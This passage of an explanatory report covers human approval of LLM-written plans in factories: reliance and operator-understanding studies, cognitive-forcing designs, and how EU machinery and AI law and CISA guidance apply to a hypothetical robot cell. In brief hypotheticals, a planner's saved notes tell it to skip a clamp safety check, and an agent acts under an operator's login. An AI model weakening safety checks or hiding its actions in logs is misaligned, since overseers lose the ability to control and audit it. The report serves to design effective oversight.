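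Figliè and colleagues measured intended reliance by asking participants how likely they were to act "based solely on the information" from their interface, and found no significant difference between the chatbot and the dashboard. Participants only reported what they would do and never had to accept or refuse a wrong answer, so the study doesn't show how the managers would have behaved when the chatbot was mistaken. Figliè and colleagues recommend combining the two interfaces, so that people can ask questions and still inspect the underlying data.

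### Trust, reliance and who took part

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, distinguishes reliance from trust. Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire. Reliance is what people do with the AI's advice. An operator may distrust a planner and approve its plans anyway because the line is behind schedule. Another may trust it highly only because it tends to agree with them. Reliance is appropriate if people accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice, so researchers need to know which advice was wrong to measure it.

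Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies that measured reliance on AI, selected from 729 search results. Twenty of the studies had novice participants, and seven used a simulated AI. Attempts to improve reliance, for example by adding explanations, had a positive effect in seven studies, a negative one in five and no clear effect in six. The review therefore offers little help to a factory choosing an approval screen for experienced machinists. Experts may catch more errors because they know the machine, but the radiologists' results show that experts can also follow wrong advice about half the time.

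In 20 of the 22 studies, participants also made their decisions in sequence, typically answering alone before they saw the AI's advice and could change their answer. Researchers like this method because they can see when advice has turned a right answer into a wrong one. It is a poor match for approval gates, though, because an approver in a factory usually sees the proposal first. Answering first is also meant to reduce overreliance, so overreliance may be lower in these studies than with an ordinary approval screen.

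In *Human-in-the-loop and large language models in smart manufacturing*, a review published in April 2026, Sadeqi Bajestani, Mun and Kim conclude that most approaches in the manufacturing literature don't adequately address human oversight or real-time validation. They outline a system in which a human module reduces decision errors, but describe it as a way of organising research, not a validated design. In this literature, "human-in-the-loop" means that a person takes part in the decision, so a buyer can't infer from the term how many wrong plans that person would stop.

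### How to test what an operator understands

The table shows ways to test how well an operator understands a plan. The example plan, to drain, rinse and refill a mixing tank, is invented.

| Test | Example | What a right answer shows | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the next state | "What will the level be after step 4?" | The operator knows what the plan will do | The number may be written in the plan |
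| Predict after a change | "If the drain valve sticks, what happens at step 5?" | The operator knows how the plan could fail | It covers only the faults that someone thought to ask about |
| Find a planted error | A version of the plan fills the tank before draining it | The operator can spot this kind of error | They may only have noticed that it differs from an old plan |
| Answer with the simulation frozen | "Is the stirrer running?" | The operator had the fact in mind | It partly tests memory |
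| Answer while the plant runs | "Is the pressure rising or falling?" | The operator knows or can quickly find out | It interrupts the work |

In the frozen test, the researcher pauses the simulation, blanks the screens and asks about the state of the plant. Participants can't look anything up, so their answers show what they were keeping track of. Mietkiewicz and colleagues asked their questions during the faults instead. Live questions are probably closer to an approver's job, since approvers may look things up and can't pause a real reactor. A factory could still use frozen questions in training, on the simulation it uses to test plans.

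None of these tests directly measures whether operators understand why the plan does what it does. The simplest way to test that is to ask a question such as "Why does the tank have to be drained before it is filled?" and have an engineer mark the answer. This takes longer than a multiple-choice test, and engineers may disagree about the marking, but a wrong answer in the operator's own words can reveal a misunderstanding that a multiple-choice answer would hide.

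Scores also need to be corrected for guessing. An operator who knows the answers to 60 per cent of the questions and guesses the rest from four options will score 70 per cent on average (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25). Tests with planted errors need to include sound plans, because an operator who rejects every plan will catch every error. The balanced accuracy that Senoner and colleagues used for good and defective boards would also work for sound and faulty plans.

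A factory should measure understanding separately from performance because performance can improve while understanding declines, as apparently happened in the formaldehyde plant. The loss of awareness did no visible harm there while the AI's suggestions were good, but it would matter if the AI failed halfway through a fault or met a fault outside its model. An operator who had followed the shortened procedure might not know which valves the procedure had already changed. Researchers could test this by switching the suggestion box off without warning and comparing how well the groups cope.

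### Making the operator answer first

Some designs try to stop people from agreeing with an AI without thinking. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, summarise earlier work on "cognitive forcing", which includes showing the AI's recommendation only after people have made their own decision, delaying the recommendation, and making people wait before they can move on. They describe these designs as effective but unpopular. The designs also leave people without the AI's help while they decide, which removes much of the reason for having it.

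Zhang and colleagues note that research on AI recommendations has mostly used simple, artificial tasks with lay participants. These designs may work for factory operators who approve machine plans, but there is little evidence either way.

Before an approval gate shows the AI's plan for a stopped conveyor, it could ask the operator what they would do first. If the operator writes "check the motor" and the AI proposes to run the belt in reverse, the disagreement is a good reason to look more closely. Another version shows the plan but hides a result, such as the tank level after filling, and unlocks the approve button only when the operator's prediction is close to the simulated value. This works only if the plan doesn't state the level, or the operator will copy it. A poor question can also do harm, because an operator who has committed to a wrong answer may defend it and reject a correct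 plan.

The time added depends mainly on the number of questions. If each takes 30 seconds, asking one before every step of a 20-step plan adds ten minutes, while asking three for the whole plan adds a minute and a half. That is half of the three minutes an operator might have to judge a recovery plan. But in the formaldehyde plant, participants with the AI responded to the nitrogen fault about 200 seconds sooner than those without it. A single 30-second question would have used about a seventh of the time saved, and might have restored some of the lost awareness.

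People who dislike the questions will try to get around them, as many coders did with permission requests. They might share answers or habitually type whatever worked last time. The software can make this harder by basing its questions on the machine's current state, so that the answers change when it does.

Zhang and colleagues tested a gentler alternative with 32 professional pilots, who had to choose an airport for an emergency landing or other diversion. Some versions of the software recommended airports. Another gave no recommendations but pointed out possible problems at nearby airports, such as a wet runway, throughout the normal flight. Pilots accepted this continuous support better and thought more about matters that the software didn't cover. They decided faster when it was combined with recommendations. The researchers had also expected it to reduce overreliance, but they don't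 highlight such a result. In a factory, the software could likewise show the operator small changes in the machine throughout the shift, so that a recovery plan doesn't come as a surprise.

### Whether a simpler check would do

The main objection to asking operators questions is that the software either has the answer already or has no way to check theirs. If a sensor can detect whether the tank is empty, an ordinary precondition check can block the step. If no sensor can, a careless "yes" will pass.

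This objection applies to questions that a sensor already answers. But a question is still worth asking when only a person can see the answer, such as whether a lathe's tool is inside the workpiece. The software can't check the reply, but the reply gives it new information, and the record shows who supplied it. Questions with known answers are useful as an occasional test of whether the approver is paying attention.

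A better display may often be enough. The heatmaps at Siemens greatly improved inspection without measurably slowing it down. In the formaldehyde plant, the group with prioritised alarms and no AI made significantly fewer errors during the alarm flood than the group without prioritised alarms, although its control settings were less accurate. Amazu and colleagues compared these two groups on about 30 measures, so one or two of the differences could be due to chance. Still, sorting the alarms is cheap, and the AI didn't significantly reduce errors during the flood.

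A short compulsory delay is even simpler because nobody has to write questions. It gives operators time to think, but impatient ones can wait it out without considering the plan.

An experiment could settle much of this by giving real operators the same plans, with the same planted errors, on four kinds of screen: a plain one, one with a ten-second delay, one that highlights what to check, and one that asks a question. The researchers would count the errors caught and the sound plans rejected, record the time taken, and test each operator's understanding separately. They would need about 80 planted errors for each kind of screen to have a good chance of distinguishing a catch rate of 20 per cent from one of 40 per cent. If each operator saw four errors, the experiment would need at least 80 operators, and probably more because one person's answers tend to be similar. The entire available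 shift at the Siemens factory was 56 people, so several factories would have to take part.

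## What European law and control-system guidance require

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), requires some machines to show operators what they are about to do and why, and the AI Act requires some AI systems to enable people to oversee them. European law doesn't require a manufacturer to run an experiment like the one described above before selling an AI planner. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is voluntary guidance for control systems that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote with Australia's cyber security centre and seven other agencies.

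A hypothetical example illustrates how these texts apply. In March 2027, a company puts on the market a cell in which a robot arm loads castings into a milling machine. For each order, an LLM writes a plan, software runs it in simulation, and the operator approves every step on a screen that gives a one-line reason for each. The cell has a fence, and opening its gate stops the arm regardless of the planner's commands. The LLM doesn't change after sale, but the planner saves notes on earlier jobs and uses them to write later plans.

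### Planned actions in the Machinery Regulation

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, replacing a 2006 directive. Its ergonomics section (Annex III, section 1.1.6, point (g)) requires certain machines, "where relevant", to give operators understandable information about planned actions, for example what the machine will do next and why.

A screen that shows only the next command covers the "what", and the planner's one-line reason appears to cover the "why". If the reason had no influence on the plan, it arguably isn't why the machine acts, but the Regulation contains no test for this. Point (g) also doesn't mention the conditions under which a plan would go wrong.

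Section 1.1.6 is meant to reduce operators' discomfort, fatigue and stress, and point (g) is one of its seven principles. The Regulation doesn't require the machine to wait for approval. Section 1.2.3 allows a machine in automatic mode to start without intervention, provided this doesn't lead to a hazardous situation. The company could therefore remove the approval gate, keep displaying the plans, and still satisfy point (g).

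Two of the other principles could count against an approval gate. Manufacturers should avoid monitoring that requires lengthy concentration, and an operator who reads 20 steps for every casting all day has to concentrate for long periods. They should also avoid letting the machine set the pace of work, as a planner does if it acts unless someone vetoes the plan within ten seconds.

### Which machines are self-evolving

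Point (g) covers machinery meant to have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" and to operate with varying levels of autonomy. It doesn't cover an ordinary CNC machine. The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so it is less clear whether point (g) covers an LLM planner.

On a narrow reading, the term covers only software that keeps learning after sale. Most deployed models have fixed parameters, as the testing company Intertek points out in *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery* (2025), so few machines would qualify. Intertek prefers a reading based on what a system is capable of, under which even a pre-trained model may qualify if it adapts during operation. Intertek sells compliance services and would gain from a broad reading, but the wording does include "logic" as well as behaviour.

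The hypothetical planner probably qualifies because its notes change how it plans. Without the notes, it would only use the same model to write a new plan for each order, and the company could reasonably argue that it does or doesn't qualify.

The European Commission is preparing a guide that may settle the question, though it won't be legally binding. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the Commission had released four partial chapters by 11 November 2026. None covers section 1.1.6, and the editors had not yet agreed on the text about AI safety functions. A company selling a cell in March would be wise to follow point (g) anyway, since displaying a plan and the reason for it takes little work.

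A factory can also become a manufacturer without intending to. When machines are arranged and controlled to work as an integral whole, the Regulation treats them as one machine, and it counts a company that builds machinery for its own use as a manufacturer. A factory that buys a robot arm, a conveyor and a milling machine and puts them under an LLM planner may therefore have to meet these requirements itself. Machines specially designed for research and temporary use in laboratories are exempt, and this exemption may cover some university demonstrators.

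### The approve button as a machine control

Some of the most important requirements for an approval gate apply to all machinery, self-evolving or not. Under section 1.2.2, if one control can perform several actions, the machine must clearly display the action and, where necessary, require confirmation. This applies to an approve button, because each press may start a different movement. A screen that reads "Approve step 7?" would be hard to justify under this rule because it doesn't describe the action, as "Move arm to milling machine, door open, casting in gripper" does.

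The same section requires either that the operator can make sure, from each control position, that nobody is in the danger zone, or that the control system prevents a start while someone is there. If neither is possible, the system must give a warning and enough time to leave before the machine starts. This matters if the approver sits in an office. Opening the gate on the invented cell stops the arm, but a technician could step inside and close the gate behind them. The company would need a sensor that detects people, or a button placed where the operator can see the whole cell.

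Section 1.2.1 requires that reasonably foreseeable human errors not lead to hazardous situations. Approving a dangerous step without noticing the danger is foreseeable, since most of Anthropic's testers failed to refuse a dangerous command. The Regulation also requires the manufacturer to design hazards out first, then add protective measures, and only then inform users about the remaining risks. If the company removed the fence and relied on operators to refuse dangerous movements, the cell would probably fail these requirements, however well the operators understood the plans. In a cell that complies, step approval mainly protects the castings and the machines.

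Self-evolving machinery has further requirements. Its control system must not make it act beyond its "defined task and movement space", and it must be possible to correct the machine at all times. Simulation can show that one plan stays within that space, but a limit in the robot's controller applies to every plan, including one approved by mistake.

The control system must also prevent changes to settings or rules that could lead to hazardous situations, including changes the machine makes itself. The planner could cause such a change through its notes, for example by writing "clamp check always passes, skip it" after 50 uneventful jobs. The company should keep the clamp check in the PLC, where the notes can't affect it.

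The two record-keeping rules do not clearly require a record of who approved which step. Software-based safety systems in self-evolving machinery must record data about their safety decisions, and that data must remain available for a year. Records of interventions and of new safety software versions must remain available for five years.

### When a planner counts as high-risk

Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act apply only to high-risk systems. A factory's AI planner can qualify as high-risk in two ways. Under Article 6(1), it qualifies if it is either a safety component of a regulated product or such a product itself, and an independent body must assess that product before sale. It also qualifies if it serves one of the purposes listed in Annex III of the AI Act.

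*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act from 27 July 2026, narrows the term "safety component" to exclude AI used solely for non-safety aspects of functions such as automation, performance optimisation and quality control. AI still qualifies if its failure would endanger health and safety, so calling the planner a "production optimiser" doesn't settle whether it is a safety component. The company has to consider the worst plan the planner could write. If the fence, the interlocks and the controller's limits would protect people from that plan, the planner is probably not a safety component. The definition also mentions danger to property, so the company should consider what would happen if the arm hit the milling machine.

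A safety component is high-risk under Article 6(1) only if the product needs an independent assessment. The Machinery Regulation requires one for self-evolving machine-learning systems that ensure safety functions, such as stopping an arm when a person approaches. Ordinary robot cells and metal-milling machines are not on its list of products that need one. Mayer Brown (2026) reports that the Commission published draft guidelines on classification on 19 May 2026. The amendment has since changed the definition.

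The table compares the invented planner with systems that do other jobs.

| What the AI does | High-risk? | Rules on oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Orders steps and sets their values, while separate guards protect people | Probably not | Machinery Regulation, from 20 January 2027 |
| Keeps learning in use and decides when the arm must stop for a person | Yes, as a safety component | Machinery Regulation, plus AI requirements that must apply by 2 August 2028 |
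| Assigns jobs to workers according to their past behaviour | Yes, as an employment use | Articles 13 and 14 directly, from 2 December 2027 |
| Acts as a safety component in a public water or electricity supply | Yes, as critical infrastructure | Articles 13 and 14 directly, from 2 December 2027 |

The second row reflects a compromise. The 2026 amendment moved machinery to a part of the AI Act's Annex I for which Articles 13 and 14 don't apply directly. Instead, the Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect those articles and other provisions, and the new requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. The provisions to be carried over don't include Article 26, which requires companies that use high-risk AI to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Workplace safety law still requires employers to train people on their equipment,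 but it doesn't cover approving an AI's plans.

AI in machinery can still be high-risk through Annex III, as IBF Solutions notes. The category most likely to apply to a factory is employment, which covers AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) includes it among the stand-alone uses whose start date moved. If a factory had an AI system score its approvers, that system could fall under Articles 13 and 14, whereas an ordinary spreadsheet used to count missed errors would not.

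For high-risk systems already on the market when the AI Act's rules start to apply, the requirements generally apply only after a significant change in design. Replacing the LLM might be such a change, so a factory should ask its supplier about this before accepting an update that replaces it.

### Articles 13 and 14 applied to the planner

The invented planner probably isn't high-risk, but the two articles are still a useful test of its design. The Machinery Regulation will also have to reflect them for some AI. The 2026 amendment didn't change the wording of either article.

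Article 13 covers information for the deployer, here the factory. Paragraph 1 requires the system to be transparent enough for the factory to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Paragraph 2 requires instructions that are clear, complete, correct and comprehensible. Agent Liability EU, a website about the Act, argues that instructions only an AI specialist could follow would fail this requirement.

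Paragraph 3 requires the instructions to identify the provider and describe the system's purpose, accuracy and limitations, including foreseeable circumstances that could create risks. They must also cover planned changes to the system, the measures for human oversight, the computing resources and maintenance it needs, and, where relevant, how to use its logs. For the invented cell, the instructions should explain that the simulation doesn't account for objects people have left inside the fence. The company could comply by putting this explanation in a manual, even if the approver never reads it.

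Article 14(1) requires the system to be designed so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Under paragraph 2, this oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. The provider either builds these measures into the system or identifies measures for the factory to carry out.

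Paragraph 4 of the European Commission's *Article 14* lists what the design must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The table applies each clause to the cell.

| Clause | What the overseer must be able to do | The invented planner |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies | The simulation shows a plan working, but the screen should also list what the simulation leaves out |
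| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output | A warning in training is a start, and planted errors with feedback would be a better reminder |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Each step must show its values and units as well as its name |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The operator can refuse a step, but needs a way to finish the job without the planner |
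| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | Stopping the LLM is not enough if the arm is still carrying out the last approved step |

Paragraph 5 requires two people to verify certain biometric identifications. It doesn't require a second signature on a machine plan.

Clause (a) is about understanding the system. An operator could know that the planner sometimes picks the wrong casting and still not notice that it has done so in today's plan. Clause (c) comes closer to covering individual plans, because the plan is the output the operator has to interpret.

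Clause (b) requires awareness of automation bias, but it is easier to make people aware of the bias than to help them resist it. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* describes responsibility for reducing the bias as unevenly divided between providers and deployers. In the cell, the company designs the screen and the factory decides how many plans one person approves per shift. Both affect how closely that person reads the plans.

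The power to reverse an output does not help once the cutter has removed metal. For irreversible steps, the operator needs to be able to refuse the step before it runs, so step approval is more useful than a stop button.

### Language models in control systems

CISA and its partners address their advice to owners and operators of critical infrastructure, which may not include a plant that mills castings. The advice still fits such a plant because its PLCs and robots are operational technology.

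The agencies warn that AI can invent plausible but false information, and conclude that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for operational technology. Under this voluntary guidance, an LLM could still propose the order in which an arm loads castings, but it should not be used to determine whether anyone is inside the fence.

Some decisions are harder to classify. Choosing the order of steps is a safety decision if the wrong order would release the clamp while the spindle is still turning. An interlock that keeps the clamp closed until the spindle stops takes that decision away from the LLM.

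The agencies advise limiting the use of AI for active control without a human in the loop, and note that problems can escalate before operators notice them. Approving each step follows this advice more closely than approving a whole plan with one click. The agencies also want operators to keep their manual skills and to check AI output against other evidence, such as a separate sensor or their own senses. This is a reason for operators to approve steps beside the cell.

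The company's simulation only partly meets the guidance on testing. The agencies recommend that testing begin on test infrastructure and become more realistic, including some tests with real hardware, before an AI system enters production. Simulating each new plan is a useful extra check, but it doesn't replace testing the planner with a real arm.

The agencies encourage operators to ask for documentation of how an AI reached its decision. They also say it is still an open question whether current explanation techniques are adequate for operational technology. A one-line reason from the planner would therefore be weak evidence that its decisions are explainable.

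Two cybersecurity recommendations also affect the approval gate. The agencies prefer designs that send data out of the control network without giving the AI permanent access back in. A cloud-based LLM that can send commands straight to the arm has that access, and a fault or an attacker could bypass the approval screen. It would be safer for the LLM to return a plan to a local program that releases only approved steps. The agencies also want logs to identify the AI separately from any human user. If an agent clicked on a control panel under an operator's login, no one could tell from the log whether the agent or the operator had pressed the button.

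### What a manufacturer would have to show

It is easier to prove compliance with a duty to provide information than with a duty to enable understanding. The table lists the two duties separately, with evidence the company could offer for its cell. The texts don't prescribe these particular tests.

| Text | Duty | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation, 1.1.6(g) | Communicate planned actions comprehensibly | The approval screens, and operators' explanations of sample plans in their own words |
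| AI Act, Article 13 | Inform the factory | The instructions, with measured accuracy and known causes of failure |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Enable people to oversee the system | Trials in which operators interpret plans, find planted errors, refuse steps and stop the cell |
| AI Act, Article 4 | Support staff's AI literacy | Training materials and attendance records |
| CISA's guidance | None, because it is voluntary | Hardware tests, logs, and drills without the AI |

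Article 4 applies to AI systems whether or not they are high-risk. Before July 2026, companies had to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy as far as they could. They now have to take measures to support it, but they needn't "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual".

None of these texts requires proof that the person approving a plan has understood it, or sets a minimum share of wrong plans that approvers must catch. A company could argue that clear screens, good instructions and a working stop button are enough to comply.

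A regulator could answer that argument by pointing to the words "effectively overseen" in Article 14. If the company's own trials showed that operators approved 16 of 20 planted errors, the company would find it difficult to maintain that people could effectively oversee the planner. The same result would cast doubt on whether the screens communicate plans comprehensibly. But this gives companies a reason not to run such trials, because they would have to explain a bad result.

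Technical standards could remove that incentive by specifying a test, but so far they don't. Certifico's list matches section 1.1.6 with general standards on risk assessment, ergonomic design and physical performance. The first standard officially recognised under the AI Act, in October 2026, covers quality management, according to IBF Solutions.

Until a standard exists, the company could run its own trial with planted errors, using operators who resemble its customers' staff, including some on a night shift. If most of them can explain the plan but miss a casting of the wrong size, the company could add a warning to the screen. But wherever the mistake could hurt someone, a better remedy under the Machinery Regulation's order of measures is a sensor that measures the casting and blocks the step before the operator has to decide.
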